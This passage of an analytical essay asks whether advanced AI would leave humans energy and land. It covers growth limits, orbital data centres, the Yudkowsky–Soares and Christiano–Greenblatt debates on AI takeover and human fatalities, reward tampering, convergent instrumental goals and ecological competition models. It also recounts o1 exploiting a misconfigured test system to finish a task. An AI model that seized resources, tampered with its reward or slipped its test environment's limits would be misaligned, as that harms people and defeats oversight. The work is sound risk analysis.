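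AI could also affect how much energy the rest of the economy uses. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth due to AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 percent by 2035. Known ways of using AI to save energy could reduce demand by about 3 percent if companies adopted them widely. The two effects might roughly cancel out, although these estimates do not account for AGI that could do every job.

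With faster growth, AI would become a major user of electricity. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that AI will use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050. They assume that AI's demand grows by 15 percent a year, while other electricity use has been growing by about 3 percent. But if AI started from 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, the two would not be equal at those rates until the late 2050s. The starting figure also seems to include all data centres, not only those for AI.

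### Data centres in orbit

Some companies hope to avoid the limits of the grid by putting data centres in orbit. A satellite in the right orbit gets sunlight almost all the time and needs no land, cooling water or grid connection. Early in 2026, SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as AI data centres.

The existing projects are much smaller. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with one powerful AI chip in November 2025, and in the same month Google announced plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027. Google estimated that launch prices would have to fall to about $200 a kilogram before the annual cost of launching and running such a system was comparable to the energy costs of a data centre on the ground. It thought prices might fall that far by the mid-2030s. The cheapest launches cost about $1,500 a kilogram in 2025.

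Nachtrieb and Smith say that a data centre in space can lose heat only by radiation, so companies won't get the free cooling they hope for. A flat radiator at 27°C gives off about 900 watts per square metre from its two sides. A data centre that uses 1 GW, like the largest on Earth, would need more than a square kilometre of radiators and about three square kilometres of solar panels. This is possible in principle, but a company would have to launch all of it. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would stand to gain from such launches.

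Even if orbital data centres served only AIs, they could help people by reducing demand on Earth's power grids. But they would not produce food, and companies would still need materials from Earth to make the chips and satellites. Useful orbits are also limited, which is why Korinek and Lockwood include them among the things governments could tax.

### Limits to growth over centuries

Humanity uses about $2 \times 10^{13}$ watts of power, and about $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ watts of sunlight reach the Earth. The sunlight is therefore about 8,500 times as much as we use, which sounds like an inexhaustible supply. But if energy use grows by a fraction $g$ each year, it reaches that level after

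$$t = \frac{\ln 8500}{\ln(1+g)}$$

years. This is 306 years at 3 percent growth and only 65 years at 15 percent. Doubling thirteen times is enough to multiply energy use by 8,192, and something that grows by 15 percent a year doubles about every five years. Nachtrieb and Smith, who treat growth as continuous, get 302 and 60 years.

Even fusion, the process that powers the Sun, may not remove this limit. One possible fuel is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in seawater. Based on Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the oceans contain enough of it to supply the world at the present rate for about 25 billion years. If energy use grew by 15 percent a year, it would last about 150 years. Ten times as much deuterium would last only about 16 years longer, because energy use would by then be so high.

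Having more fuel also does nothing about waste heat. Nearly all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat, including the energy that runs a computer. The Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more. The power that an object radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Warming the Earth's surface from an average of 15°C to 18°C, or from 288 to 291 kelvin, would therefore increase radiation by a factor of

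$$\left(\frac{291}{288}\right)^4 \approx 1.042.$$

The Earth absorbs about 70 percent of the sunlight that reaches it. Extra heat equal to 4.2 percent of the absorbed sunlight, or about 250 times our present energy use, would be enough to cause 3 degrees of warming. The calculation leaves out complications such as melting ice, which would make the warming worse. Nachtrieb and Smith consider a much more extreme limit, at which waste heat would raise the surface to the boiling point of water.

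The table shows how soon the world would reach each limit if all its energy use kept growing at the same rate.

| Limit | At 3 percent growth | At 15 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 3°C | 187 years | 40 years |
| Energy use equals all sunlight reaching the Earth | 306 years | 65 years |
| Waste heat brings the surface to 100°C | 338 years | 71 years |
| Deuterium in the oceans runs out | 691 years | 157 years |

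The heat limits apply to energy that would not otherwise have heated the Earth's surface, such as fusion power or solar power that satellites beam down from space. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. People could offset some of the warming by reflecting sunlight, but that would leave less for crops and solar panels. Computers in orbit would largely avoid the problem, since most of their heat would go into space. Like other forms of pollution, waste heat could kill people without anyone taking resources from them.

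None of these dates is a forecast. The world's energy use grew by only about 2 percent a year between 1964 and 2024, and the 15 percent figure describes data centres, which use less than 0.3 percent of the world's energy. If data centres alone grew at 15 percent a year, in about 107 years they would need as much power as all the sunlight reaching the Earth. That is only 42 years later than if all energy use grew at that rate, although data centres start from a base about 360 times smaller. But growth would probably slow long before then. Nachtrieb and Smith suggest that rising energy prices would make AI less profitable and discourage companies from building more of it.

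Leaving the Earth postpones the limits further, since most of the Sun's light misses our planet. But growth at a constant percentage could not continue forever. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, which exponential growth eventually overtakes. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that growth of 15 percent a year would do so in less than 250 years.

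### When the total behaves as fixed

Over a few months or years, the supply of memory chips, grid connections and electricity in a crowded region is close to fixed. If data centres take more, other customers get less until new factories and power stations open. Over a few decades, companies can produce more of all these things, and people can find substitutes for most metals. Energy supply can also grow over decades, but after centuries of steady growth, waste heat would limit energy use on Earth even if fuel were unlimited.

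These periods would be shorter if AI grew faster. If its demand for electricity doubled every year and a power station took five years to build, demand would be 32 times as high by the time the station opened. AGI might also build power stations faster, so it is hard to know whether supply would keep up with demand. But even a temporary shortage of food could be fatal.

Land stays closest to fixed in all three periods, like the fixed factor in Korinek's model. Farmers have got far more out of it, but slowly, with the world's average cereal yield roughly tripling since the early 1960s. AI needs very little land now. But if AI's growth raised the world's total energy use 8,500-fold, and all of that energy came from sunlight on Earth, solar panels would have to cover all the land and sea, leaving nowhere to grow food.

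## Whether abundant resources would leave humans a share

The Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that could work in space would find far more energy there than it could get by covering farmland with solar panels. Some optimists therefore think the supply is already so large, even without more production, that AI would have no reason to take the small part that people need.

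### The separation argument

Moravec in 1991, and Schmidhuber more recently, expected machines to move into space. The Earth contains about 0.0003 percent of the solar system's mass, and machines don't need its air or soil. A superintelligence might also want things that people have never thought of, and ignore most of what people value. On this view, humans and AI would separate instead of competing.

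Abundant resources would leave humans a share only if the AI found it easier to get materials and energy elsewhere than to take them from people, needed nothing that exists only where people live, and did not run short before it could leave Earth. People could improve their chances by making Earth's resources harder to seize or by giving up materials that the AI wanted.

The condition about running short is the hardest to meet, because an AI would begin on Earth. Asteroids contain vast amounts of metal, but mining companies still dig in Australia and Chile because it is much cheaper. An AI might launch rockets more cheaply than humans can, but it could probably also lower the cost of mining on Earth.

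Unusual goals would not keep an AI away from our resources either. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Humans evolved on the surface and have no special interest in what lies a hundred metres down, yet we dig enormous pits because we want things made of metal. An AI that cared only about software would still need matter and energy to build and cool its computers.

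### What it would cost to leave the Earth its sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky imagines an AI that builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the whole Sun. To keep the Earth alive, the AI would have to leave a hole in the shell. It would lose the light that passed through the hole, and that is what it would give up by leaving humans the resources they need.

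The Earth has a radius $R$ of about $6.4 \times 10^6$ metres and is about $1.5 \times 10^{11}$ metres from the Sun, a distance we can call $d$. Its share of the Sun's light is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere with radius $d$:

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \left(\frac{R}{2d}\right)^2 \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}.$$

Yudkowsky compares expecting AI to leave humans a share of abundant resources to asking Bernard Arnault, whose fortune was $170 billion, for $77.18. Arnault could easily afford it but would say no.

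The arithmetic is right, but $77 is the lowest possible price. The Earth would pass a stationary hole of its own size in about a quarter of an hour, so the AI would have to keep the hole moving with the Earth or leave a ring open along the whole orbit. The Sun is also much wider than the Earth, so a shell closer to the Sun would need a bigger hole for the Sun's whole disc to be visible from Earth. The table shows what four designs would cost.

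| What the AI leaves open | Share of the Sun's light | The same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| A moving hole at the Earth's distance | 0.000000045% | $77 |
| A moving hole at Mercury's distance | 0.0014% | $2.3 million |
| A permanent ring at the Earth's distance | 0.0043% | $7.2 million |
| A permanent ring at Mercury's distance | 0.74% | $1.3 billion |

Extra collectors farther out could catch most of the light that passed through a large gap and missed the Earth, so a careful AI could reduce the energy it lost by leaving the gap.

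Besides leaving a hole for sunlight, the AI would have to point the shell's radiators away from the Earth. If the shell radiated its waste heat evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive about as much power in infrared as it now gets in sunlight, on top of the sunlight through the hole. Doubling the heat that the Earth absorbs would raise its average surface temperature from 15°C to roughly 70°C. Sparing the Earth might still use very little of the AI's resources, but it would take deliberate planning and constant maintenance, which an AI would be unlikely to provide by accident.

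People could not expect to buy the sunlight either. They would have to use it to make something the AI valued more than what the AI could make with the same light. They would face the same problem as the tenant farmer whose harvest could not cover the new rent.

Yudkowsky does not deny that rich people give money away. He argues that Arnault spends $77 on something only if he wants to, and that the size of his fortune does not make him want to. If an AI did want to keep us alive, it would not need a solar system's worth of resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

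This is a good reply to anyone who thinks abundance alone would leave humans a share. It leaves open what would happen if an AI cared about people only slightly. How much the AI would have to give up to provide for them might then matter a great deal.

### Why an AI might always want more

An AI might also leave us alone because it had enough resources. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes a kind of AI that would never have enough. Cohen's remark that finite resources make competition "unavoidable" is based on that paper's argument.

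In reinforcement learning, an AI learns to choose actions that earn it a numerical reward. An article in The Conversation uses the example of a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the AI as its reward. The AI's past rewards could have matched either the number on the box or the number the camera saw. To find out which, the AI puts a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so from then on the AI tries to control what the camera sees, regardless of the state of the world.

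An AI that wants a camera to see a 1 forever could put a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens, which takes little energy. But asteroids, cosmic rays or people might interfere, and the AI can always use more energy to make the camera a little safer. It would probably spend all the energy it can get on protecting the camera, leaving people none to grow food.

The conclusion depends on several assumptions:

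- The AI plans far ahead and tries to get as much reward as possible.
- It has no strong built-in belief that the reward comes from the box, so it takes both explanations seriously.
- It tests them if it can do so without risking much reward.
- It is able to interfere with its own feedback.
- An AI can gain enough power to take the Earth's energy, and a sufficiently advanced one would beat humans in a direct contest.

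The philosopher David Thorstad questions assumptions like the first in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He distinguishes what people reward an AI for during training from what the AI learns to pursue. Training a system with rewards does not guarantee that it will pursue reward. Cohen and colleagues themselves discuss ways to avoid the problem, such as AIs that plan only a short way ahead or that imitate people, though they have concerns about each.

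If the assumptions hold, producing more energy would not end the competition, because the AI would want the extra energy too. But the extra energy might be worth very little to it. Suppose the chance that anything ever disturbs the camera starts at 1 and halves with each unit of energy the AI acquires. With 40 units, the chance is below one in a trillion. The AI would still prefer a forty-first unit, but it would be foolish to start a war for it if the war had even a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the camera. It would attack only if people were a greater danger to the camera than a war with them.

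Yudkowsky and Soares apply similar reasoning to AIs with many goals in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another supplement to their book. A person needs only so much oxygen, but someone who also wants to make the world better can always use more resources. An AI might likewise satisfy nearly all its goals with the output of one nuclear power plant. But if one goal remained unsatisfied, or if the AI could never be certain it had achieved that goal, it would still prefer to use everything else in the universe to pursue it.

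They are right about what such an AI would prefer, but it might not act on that preference if doing so were risky. Suppose the power plant gives the AI all but a millionth of what it wants. It would take the rest of the universe if it could do so safely. But it would not risk the power plant for the last millionth unless its chance of success was better than 999,999 in a million. An AI whose goals are mostly easy to satisfy could therefore hold back while people are still able to hurt it. If it could take everything without risk, it would have little reason to hold back unless it also cared about what it would destroy.

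Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers give AIs the inexpensive things they want, so that the AIs don't have to misbehave to get them. This could backfire if an AI also wanted to take power from its developers, because it could concentrate on that once its inexpensive wants were met.

Yudkowsky expects companies to keep building AIs that are hard to satisfy. He writes that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He thinks training an AI to solve hard problems also makes it persistent. OpenAI once asked its model o1 to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the target computer had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the test system, used it to start a new copy of the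 target, and had the copy print the text.

o1 showed impressive persistence, but on a task it could finish. People may want an AI that works tirelessly on a cure for cancer and then stops. Yudkowsky's stronger point is that if many companies build superintelligences, a few modest ones would not protect us from one that wanted all the sunlight.

### A formal model of an indifferent AI

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model to test claims like the separation argument. They had in mind the physicist Frank Tipler's claim that resources are so abundant that powerful AIs would leave humanity alone.

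In the model, the universe consists of separate regions, and an AI can act in each of them. Its actions may use up or produce resources, and it can move resources between regions. The AI gives each region a value based on the region's final state, and it chooses the plan with the highest total value. It is indifferent to a region if it values every possible state of that region equally.

A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that gives back all the resources it uses and at some point yields extra. Building solar panels can be a cheap lunch, because they eventually return the energy used to build them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three results about an AI that has a cheap lunch available in a region.

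1. If the AI is indifferent to the region, and the cheap lunch does not interfere with its best plan elsewhere, then at least one of its best plans takes resources from the region.
2. If those resources would also let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, all of its best plans take resources from the region.
3. The same is true of an AI that does care about the region, if the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

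The paper illustrates this with a toy universe made of bits. The AI can burn a 0 or a 1 for a unit of energy, leaving a useless X, and it can use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, though 1s may count for more in some regions than in others.

Suppose humans live in a region whose bits are 0110 and want it to stay that way, and the only other region is 0000. If the AI is indifferent to the human region, it burns all four human bits and uses the energy to turn the other region into 1111. Without the human bits, it could have made only two 1s, by burning the other two 0s. If the AI instead values a 1 in the human region twice as much as a 1 elsewhere, it burns three bits in the other region and ends up with 1111 in the human region and a single 1 outside it. The AI has then used most of its resources on the humans' region but still destroyed the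 pattern they wanted.

Even if there is more energy elsewhere, an AI would therefore leave us alone only if taking the Earth's resources used up more resources than it yielded. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find this implausible, since people already gain a surplus from the same resources. The AI they describe would trade with people only when it gained more from trade than from force.

Thorstad thinks the theorems show very little about real AI. The first two concern an AI that doesn't care about humanity at all, and he compares that attitude to his own towards the coffee beans he grinds every morning. The third shows only that an AI will sometimes move resources from one place to another, as any sensible government does, not that it would take so much that humanity permanently lost control of its future. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank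 even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

He also argues that designers could make the AI value the human region highly. In the bit universe, this would draw resources towards people. But as the 0110 example shows, valuing the region highly does not help people if the AI wants it in a different state than they do.

Some of his other suggestions are more promising. An AI could estimate the chance that people would judge an action not to be catastrophic, and rule out the action if that chance was too low. Designers could also cap the value the AI can get from resources. A cap alone would not stop the AI from wanting more. Cohen's camera can never be more than perfectly safe, yet its owner still wants more energy. But a cap would limit what the AI could gain by taking our share, so a modest concern for people could outweigh that gain.

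Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not claim that powerful AI must be dangerous, so they disagree with Thorstad less than this exchange suggests. They conclude that people should either avoid building AIs that maximise anything or give such AIs goals that protect us. Thorstad thinks this may be fairly easy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems cannot settle whether he is right, because they take the AI's goals as given.

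### Why the Earth's resources might go first

Soares (2023) argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an indifferent AI could use the Earth as well as the Sun. He adds that burning living things for energy could let the AI start spreading through space sooner, and so reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of reach as the universe expands.

The value of this fuel depends heavily on when the AI wants it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite an estimate that an average square metre of land holds about $10^8$ joules in living matter, ten times what it receives from the Sun in a day. The total for all the world's land is about $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ joules. That is about 24 years of human energy use at the present rate, so it might be very attractive to an AI still confined to the Earth. The Sun produces the same amount in about 40 millionths of a second, so an AI that had surrounded the Sun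 would gain almost nothing by burning forests.

This kind of taking is therefore most dangerous early on, when the AI is also weakest and people may still be able to resist or bargain. But an AI could kill people without wanting anything they had. Soares said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) that "most transformations of the world aren't survivable," because humans can live only in a narrow range of conditions. If an AI covered the planet with factories as fast as it could, the waste heat alone might be fatal.

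In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Such a delay would reduce the resources it could eventually reach by well under a billionth.

A rough calculation supports him. A spacecraft leaving now at almost the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies currently up to about 16 billion light years away. Each year of delay shortens that distance by about one light year, which shrinks the reachable volume by about one part in 5 billion. A month's delay would shrink it by about one part in 60 billion.

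### Whether a little concern would be enough

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in a reply to Soares's essay that if sparing us takes such a small share of an AI's resources, even a very weak preference for keeping us alive might be enough. He estimated that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting species they will never see and honouring gods they don't believe in. Christiano thinks there are many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it.

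Soares had already written in the essay that getting an AI to care about us even slightly, and to keep caring as it became more capable, would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. In his answer to Christiano, he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but said such an AI might well replace us with a version it liked better, much as the AI in the bit universe turned 0110 into 1111.

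They also disagree about how likely an AI is to have such a preference, and there is little evidence about that. But even if it has one, abundance might not help. Suppose an AI can reach 10 billion galaxies, and sparing humans would delay it enough to put a ten-billionth of them, or one galaxy, out of reach. If it values every galaxy equally, it will spare humans only if it values their survival more than one galaxy. If it could reach 20 billion galaxies, the same delay would put two out of reach, so greater abundance would make it less willing to wait.

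The result is different if the AI cares less about each extra galaxy as it gets more. Suppose every doubling of its resources is worth the same to it. Giving up a ten-billionth of them would then lose it about $1.4 \times 10^{-10}$ of the value of one doubling, however many galaxies it has. Even very slight concern for humans would outweigh that. People with ordinary tastes are more like this second AI, since a billionaire hardly notices losing $77. Nobody knows which of the two a superintelligence would resemble.

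Competition between AIs could also put an AI that spares us at a disadvantage. Suppose two AIs are racing to expand, and each one's industry doubles every month. If both wait a month, they lose almost nothing in the long run, but if only one waits, it ends up half the size of its rival. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. Greenblatt adds that an AI might be impatient, or might care about us slightly but never act on it.

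Greenblatt estimates about an 85 percent chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and about a 20 percent chance that a small motivation would not be enough. The motivation might come from the AI's own preferences or from other beings, such as aliens, who would reward it for sparing people. Even an AI that kept people alive might not preserve much of their world. It could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, and Greenblatt expects people to lose control of the future in any case.

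He estimates that a takeover by misaligned AIs would kill about half of all people on average and have about a 25 percent chance of causing human extinction. He calls these notes speculative, and the figures are guesses. About 15 of the 25 percentage points come from industrial expansion. The rest come from AIs killing people to gain or keep power, or because they want people dead. An AI could have either motive however much energy it had.

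## How one population displaces another in biology and in evolutionary models

Moravec based his forecast on biology. "Biological species almost never survive encounters with superior competitors," he wrote in the passage Joy quoted. If that is true of people and machines, it may not matter much whether an AI cares slightly about us or has energy to spare. Biologists have studied for about a century how one population displaces another, and their results support Moravec less than he assumed.

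### Competitive exclusion

In 1934, the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause reported that when he grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond creature, in the same flask with the same food, one species died out. Under the general rule, which ecologists call competitive exclusion, two species that depend on the same limited resource in the same way cannot coexist indefinitely, because even a slight advantage lets one of them take over.

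One species can displace another without attacking it. Suppose one species can maintain its numbers when there are 5 units of food per litre of water, while the other needs 8. The first species keeps multiplying until only 5 units are left, and the other starves. The ecologist David Tilman developed this into a general theory, in which the species that can survive on the least wins. Barnett's argument that AGI could push wages below subsistence works in much the same way.

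However, Gause also found two species of *Paramecium* that could live together, because one fed mainly on bacteria floating in the water and the other on yeast at the bottom. The food was finite in both experiments, but one species died out only when the two depended on the same part of it.

### How much overlap is too much

In the 1920s, the mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently worked out equations for competing species. Let $H$ be the number of humans and $M$ the number of machines. Each population has a carrying capacity, $K_H$ or $K_M$, which is the largest number its environment could support if the other population did not exist. The equations are

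$$\frac{dH}{dt} = r_H H\left(1 - \frac{H + aM}{K_H}\right), \qquad \frac{dM}{dt} = r_M M\left(1 - \frac{M + bH}{K_M}\right).$$

Here $r_H$ and $r_M$ are how fast each population grows when it is small. Each machine uses up $a$ units of the humans' capacity, and each human uses up $b$ units of the machines' capacity. As *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) explains, the two can coexist stably if

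$$a < \frac{K_H}{K_M} < \frac{1}{b}.$$

In a world full of machines with only a handful of people, the machines use up $aK_M$ units of human capacity, so human numbers can recover only if $aK_M$ is less than $K_H$. The other half of the condition ensures that a handful of machines could multiply in a world full of people.

Suppose the environment could support 100 units of humans or 400 of machines, and each human reduces the capacity for machines by 1 unit. The table shows the sizes at which the two populations settle.

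| Cost of each machine to humans | Humans | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 67 | 333 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 375 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 400 |

Humans die out if each machine uses more than 0.25 units of human capacity. At 0.3 units, a machine still hinders a person much less than another person does, but 400 machines use 120 units, and only 100 are available.

Partial overlap is therefore enough to cause extinction when the competitor is numerous, which is a problem for the argument that machines will mostly live elsewhere. If resources in space supported a million units of machines, each unit would have to take less than a ten-thousandth of a unit from humans for humans to survive. In this model, more abundant resources in space increase the danger unless each machine's demands on the Earth shrink as fast as the number of machines grows.

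The condition for coexistence does not depend on the growth rates. Faster growth would let machines displace people sooner, but it would not let them displace people who could coexist with slower-growing machines.

The equations also show that a one-for-one trade-off between humans and machines is not enough by itself for machines to displace humans. Suppose both carrying capacities are 100 and each individual takes up one unit of the other population's capacity. Once the total reaches 100, every extra machine would mean one fewer human, but both populations stop growing at that point and neither dies out. If the machines' capacity is 101 instead, this small advantage lets them keep multiplying after human numbers have begun to fall, and humans eventually disappear.

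All of this assumes that machines can only lower the number of people the environment can support. *Models of Ecological Fitting* (2026) points out that trees compete with each other for space and light, but an environment with more trees can support more birds. If machines help produce food, people may be more like the birds. Suppose each machine adds 0.1 units to human capacity instead of using it up. Humans then settle at about 127 and machines at 273, so there are more people than there would be without machines. In Korinek's model, the first machines benefit people but later ones harm them, because land is fixed.

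In *The Limits to AIs*, an essay written with Anthropic's AI model Claude, Ugo Bardi expects people and AIs to occupy different areas, as trees and grass do on a mountain. Trees shade out grass on the lower slopes but cannot live near the summit. Solar panels work best in deserts and in space, while people prefer wetter places. Bardi estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the Earth's ice-free land is poor for solar power but decent for people.

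Bardi recognises that this would not stop AIs from covering the cloudier land with panels too. He thinks they would not bother, because the minerals for making panels are limited and AIs would put the panels where the sunlight is strongest. So in his account, a shortage of minerals protects people. Even then, he expects AIs to take most of the remaining minerals, leaving a smaller human population that might have to go back to farming.

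### Decline without a shared resource

The number $a$ measures how much one population harms another, but not how. *Evolutionary Dynamics with Fluctuating Population Sizes and Strong Mutualism* (2014) uses the same kind of term for species that eat the same food and for species that poison each other. If $a$ were 0.3, we could not tell from that value whether machines were taking people's land or polluting their air.

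A species can also decline because it shares a predator with another species. The ecologist Robert Holt named this "apparent competition" in 1977, because it looks like competition even if the two species share no food or space. Suppose foxes on an island breed fast enough to replace those killed by 5 eagles, and pigs breed fast enough to replace those killed by 12. If the eagles had only foxes to eat, they would run short of food whenever there were more than 5 of them. If they can also eat pigs, their number can rise to 12, and the foxes die out.

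In the 1990s, golden eagles settled on Santa Cruz Island, off California, where they lived largely on the piglets of feral pigs. They also ate the island's small native foxes, whose numbers fell by about 90%. Someone who counted only pigs and foxes might have wrongly concluded that the pigs were eating the foxes' food. Conservationists later moved the eagles to the mainland and killed the pigs, and the foxes recovered.

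Step 2 of the optimistic argument, that AI replaces humans only by taking what they need, therefore does not hold for populations in general. But few things prey on both people and machines, so it is less clear what could fill the eagles' role.

### What happened to South America's marsupials

Moravec wrote that once a land bridge joined the Americas, placental mammals from the north needed "only a few thousand years" to eliminate almost all the southern marsupials. The fossils of South America's native predators, the sparassodonts, do not support this. Sparassodonts were close relatives of marsupials, and some resembled foxes or sabre-toothed cats.

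In *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators (Metatheria, Sparassodonta)*, Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti (2022) used fossils to estimate how often sparassodont species appeared and died out. Extinctions began to outnumber new species about 17 million years ago, whereas placental carnivores did not reach South America until some time between 9 and 3 million years ago. These rates correlated significantly with the variety of the sparassodonts' prey, the climate, sea level and the rise of the Andes, but not with the number of other predators.

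The northern carnivores may still have worsened the decline, though they cannot have started it, because it began millions of years before they arrived. In one of the four data sets, the decline became steeper about 9 million years ago, roughly when the first of these carnivores may have arrived.

Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile (2024), in *No evidence for niche competition*, compared the climates in which the last large sparassodont, the sabre-toothed *Thylacosmilus*, had lived with those of two species of northern sabre-toothed cat. On a scale from 0 to 1, its climates overlapped with one cat's by only 0.1 and with the other's by 0.34, but nobody has found the second cat's fossils in Argentina, where *Thylacosmilus* lived. The researchers used only 28 fossil records in their main comparison and acknowledge large gaps in the evidence, so the study does little to rule out competition.

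Marsupials did not disappear either. South America still has about a hundred species of opossum and related animals, and one kind of opossum has spread north as far as Canada. Sloths, armadillos and monkeys, which lived in South America long before the land bridge, also survive there. Moravec was right that the newcomers did well, since almost half of South America's mammals now have northern ancestry. But the northern predators may largely have filled niches that native predators had already left. The parallel for AI would be machines that took over after human numbers had fallen for some reason other than competition, such as low birth rates.

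In a 2003 review, the ecologist Mark Davis found that species people bring to new places are much more likely to drive others extinct by eating or infecting them than by competing with them.

### What happened to the Neanderthals

Neanderthals seem a closer parallel, because they made tools, hunted large animals and lost their place to a species with similar abilities. Bardi thinks they needed so much of what our ancestors needed that we "left them no space to survive". The timing fits this explanation, since modern humans were living in Europe by about 45,000 years ago and Neanderthals had disappeared by about 40,000 years ago.

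But Neanderthals were also few in number and often inbred. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* (Krist Vaesen and colleagues, 2019) simulated small Neanderthal populations with no modern humans around. Many died out within 10,000 years through inbreeding, difficulty finding mates and bad luck. In contrast, *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (Axel Timmermann, 2020) could reproduce the timing and location of their disappearance only by making modern humans much better at getting food.

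Both are computer models that depend on guesses about how many Neanderthals there were and how they lived. Competition probably contributed, but nobody has shown that it was necessary. Neanderthals and modern humans also had children together, and about 2 percent of the DNA of most people outside Africa comes from Neanderthals, so Neanderthals disappeared partly by joining the population that replaced them.

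### Whether natural selection would favour helpful AI

In the Lotka–Volterra equations, machines never change how they treat people. Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao ask in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* whether natural selection would make AI more or less helpful over time.

The model divides AI into instances, each of which runs on a fixed amount of computing power. Instances with the same design and infrastructure, such as all the copies of one company's AI model, form a lineage. In each cycle of training and deployment, which takes between three months and a year, a self-directed instance spends everything it earns on making more copies of itself. An aligned instance spends a fraction $c$ of its earnings on a service to people, so it makes fewer copies.

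Helping people can be worthwhile for an AI lineage because lineages sometimes fail. In a fraction $p$ of cycles, something such as a software fault disables a whole lineage, and its instances survive only if somebody restores them. If people mainly restore the instances that helped them, helping improves a lineage's chance of surviving a failure. Without that risk, helping would seem to be a losing strategy. It may make humanity richer and better at supporting AI, but every lineage benefits from that, including those that never helped.

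Suppose people restore only aligned instances and a lineage cannot repair itself. A lineage with only self-directed instances grows quickly but dies out at the first failure. One with only aligned instances survives failures but grows more slowly between them. A lineage grows fastest in the long run when the share of aligned instances is $p/c$, where $p$ is the fraction of cycles in which a failure occurs and $c$ is the fraction of earnings that helping costs. If failures occur in 5 percent of cycles and helping costs 10 percent of earnings, that share is one half.

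A lineage that can repair itself needs less insurance. Let $h$ be its own capacity for repair, as a fraction of what people provide. If people can always tell which instances are aligned, the share that natural selection favours is

$$f = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)h,$$

or zero if this is negative.

What matters to people is whether that share is large enough. Lo and Zhao assume that each aligned instance adds to human population growth and each self-directed instance reduces it, by amounts proportional to $\beta_+$ and $\beta_-$. These effects get stronger as AIs become more numerous relative to people. If nothing limits their strength, they eventually outweigh everything else that affects human numbers, so humanity survives only if the benefits are greater than the harm. The share of aligned instances must therefore be greater than

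$$f_{\text{req}} = \frac{\beta_-}{\beta_+ + \beta_-}.$$

If a self-directed instance does half as much harm as an aligned one does good, this is one third.

If a lineage's own capacity for repair is a tenth of what people provide, and the other values stay the same, natural selection favours an aligned share of 40.5 percent and humans survive. If the capacity is a fifth, the share falls to 31 percent and humans die out, because AI still does a great deal for people but not enough to make up for the harm. The outcome changes at a capacity of about 17.5 percent.

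These results hold only if AI can outgrow humanity without human help. The number of AIs then grows without limit in both cases, and in the first case the number of humans does too. The model contains no fixed stock of land or energy, so people can die out even if no resource runs out.

But Lo and Zhao assume the harm to people instead of deriving it from how AI uses resources, and they list this among the model's limitations. A self-directed AI might harm people by polluting the air or by covering their farms with solar panels. In the second case, $\beta_-$ would implicitly include competition for a fixed supply of land. The model therefore shows that extinction without a fixed total is mathematically possible, but gives no reason to expect that a real AI would cause it.

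In one version of the model, people's total capacity to restore AIs is fixed. If the number of AIs doubles, each one can expect half as much help, so $h$ doubles from a tenth to a fifth, and humanity goes extinct instead of surviving. Here the AIs compete with each other for human help without competing with people for anything.

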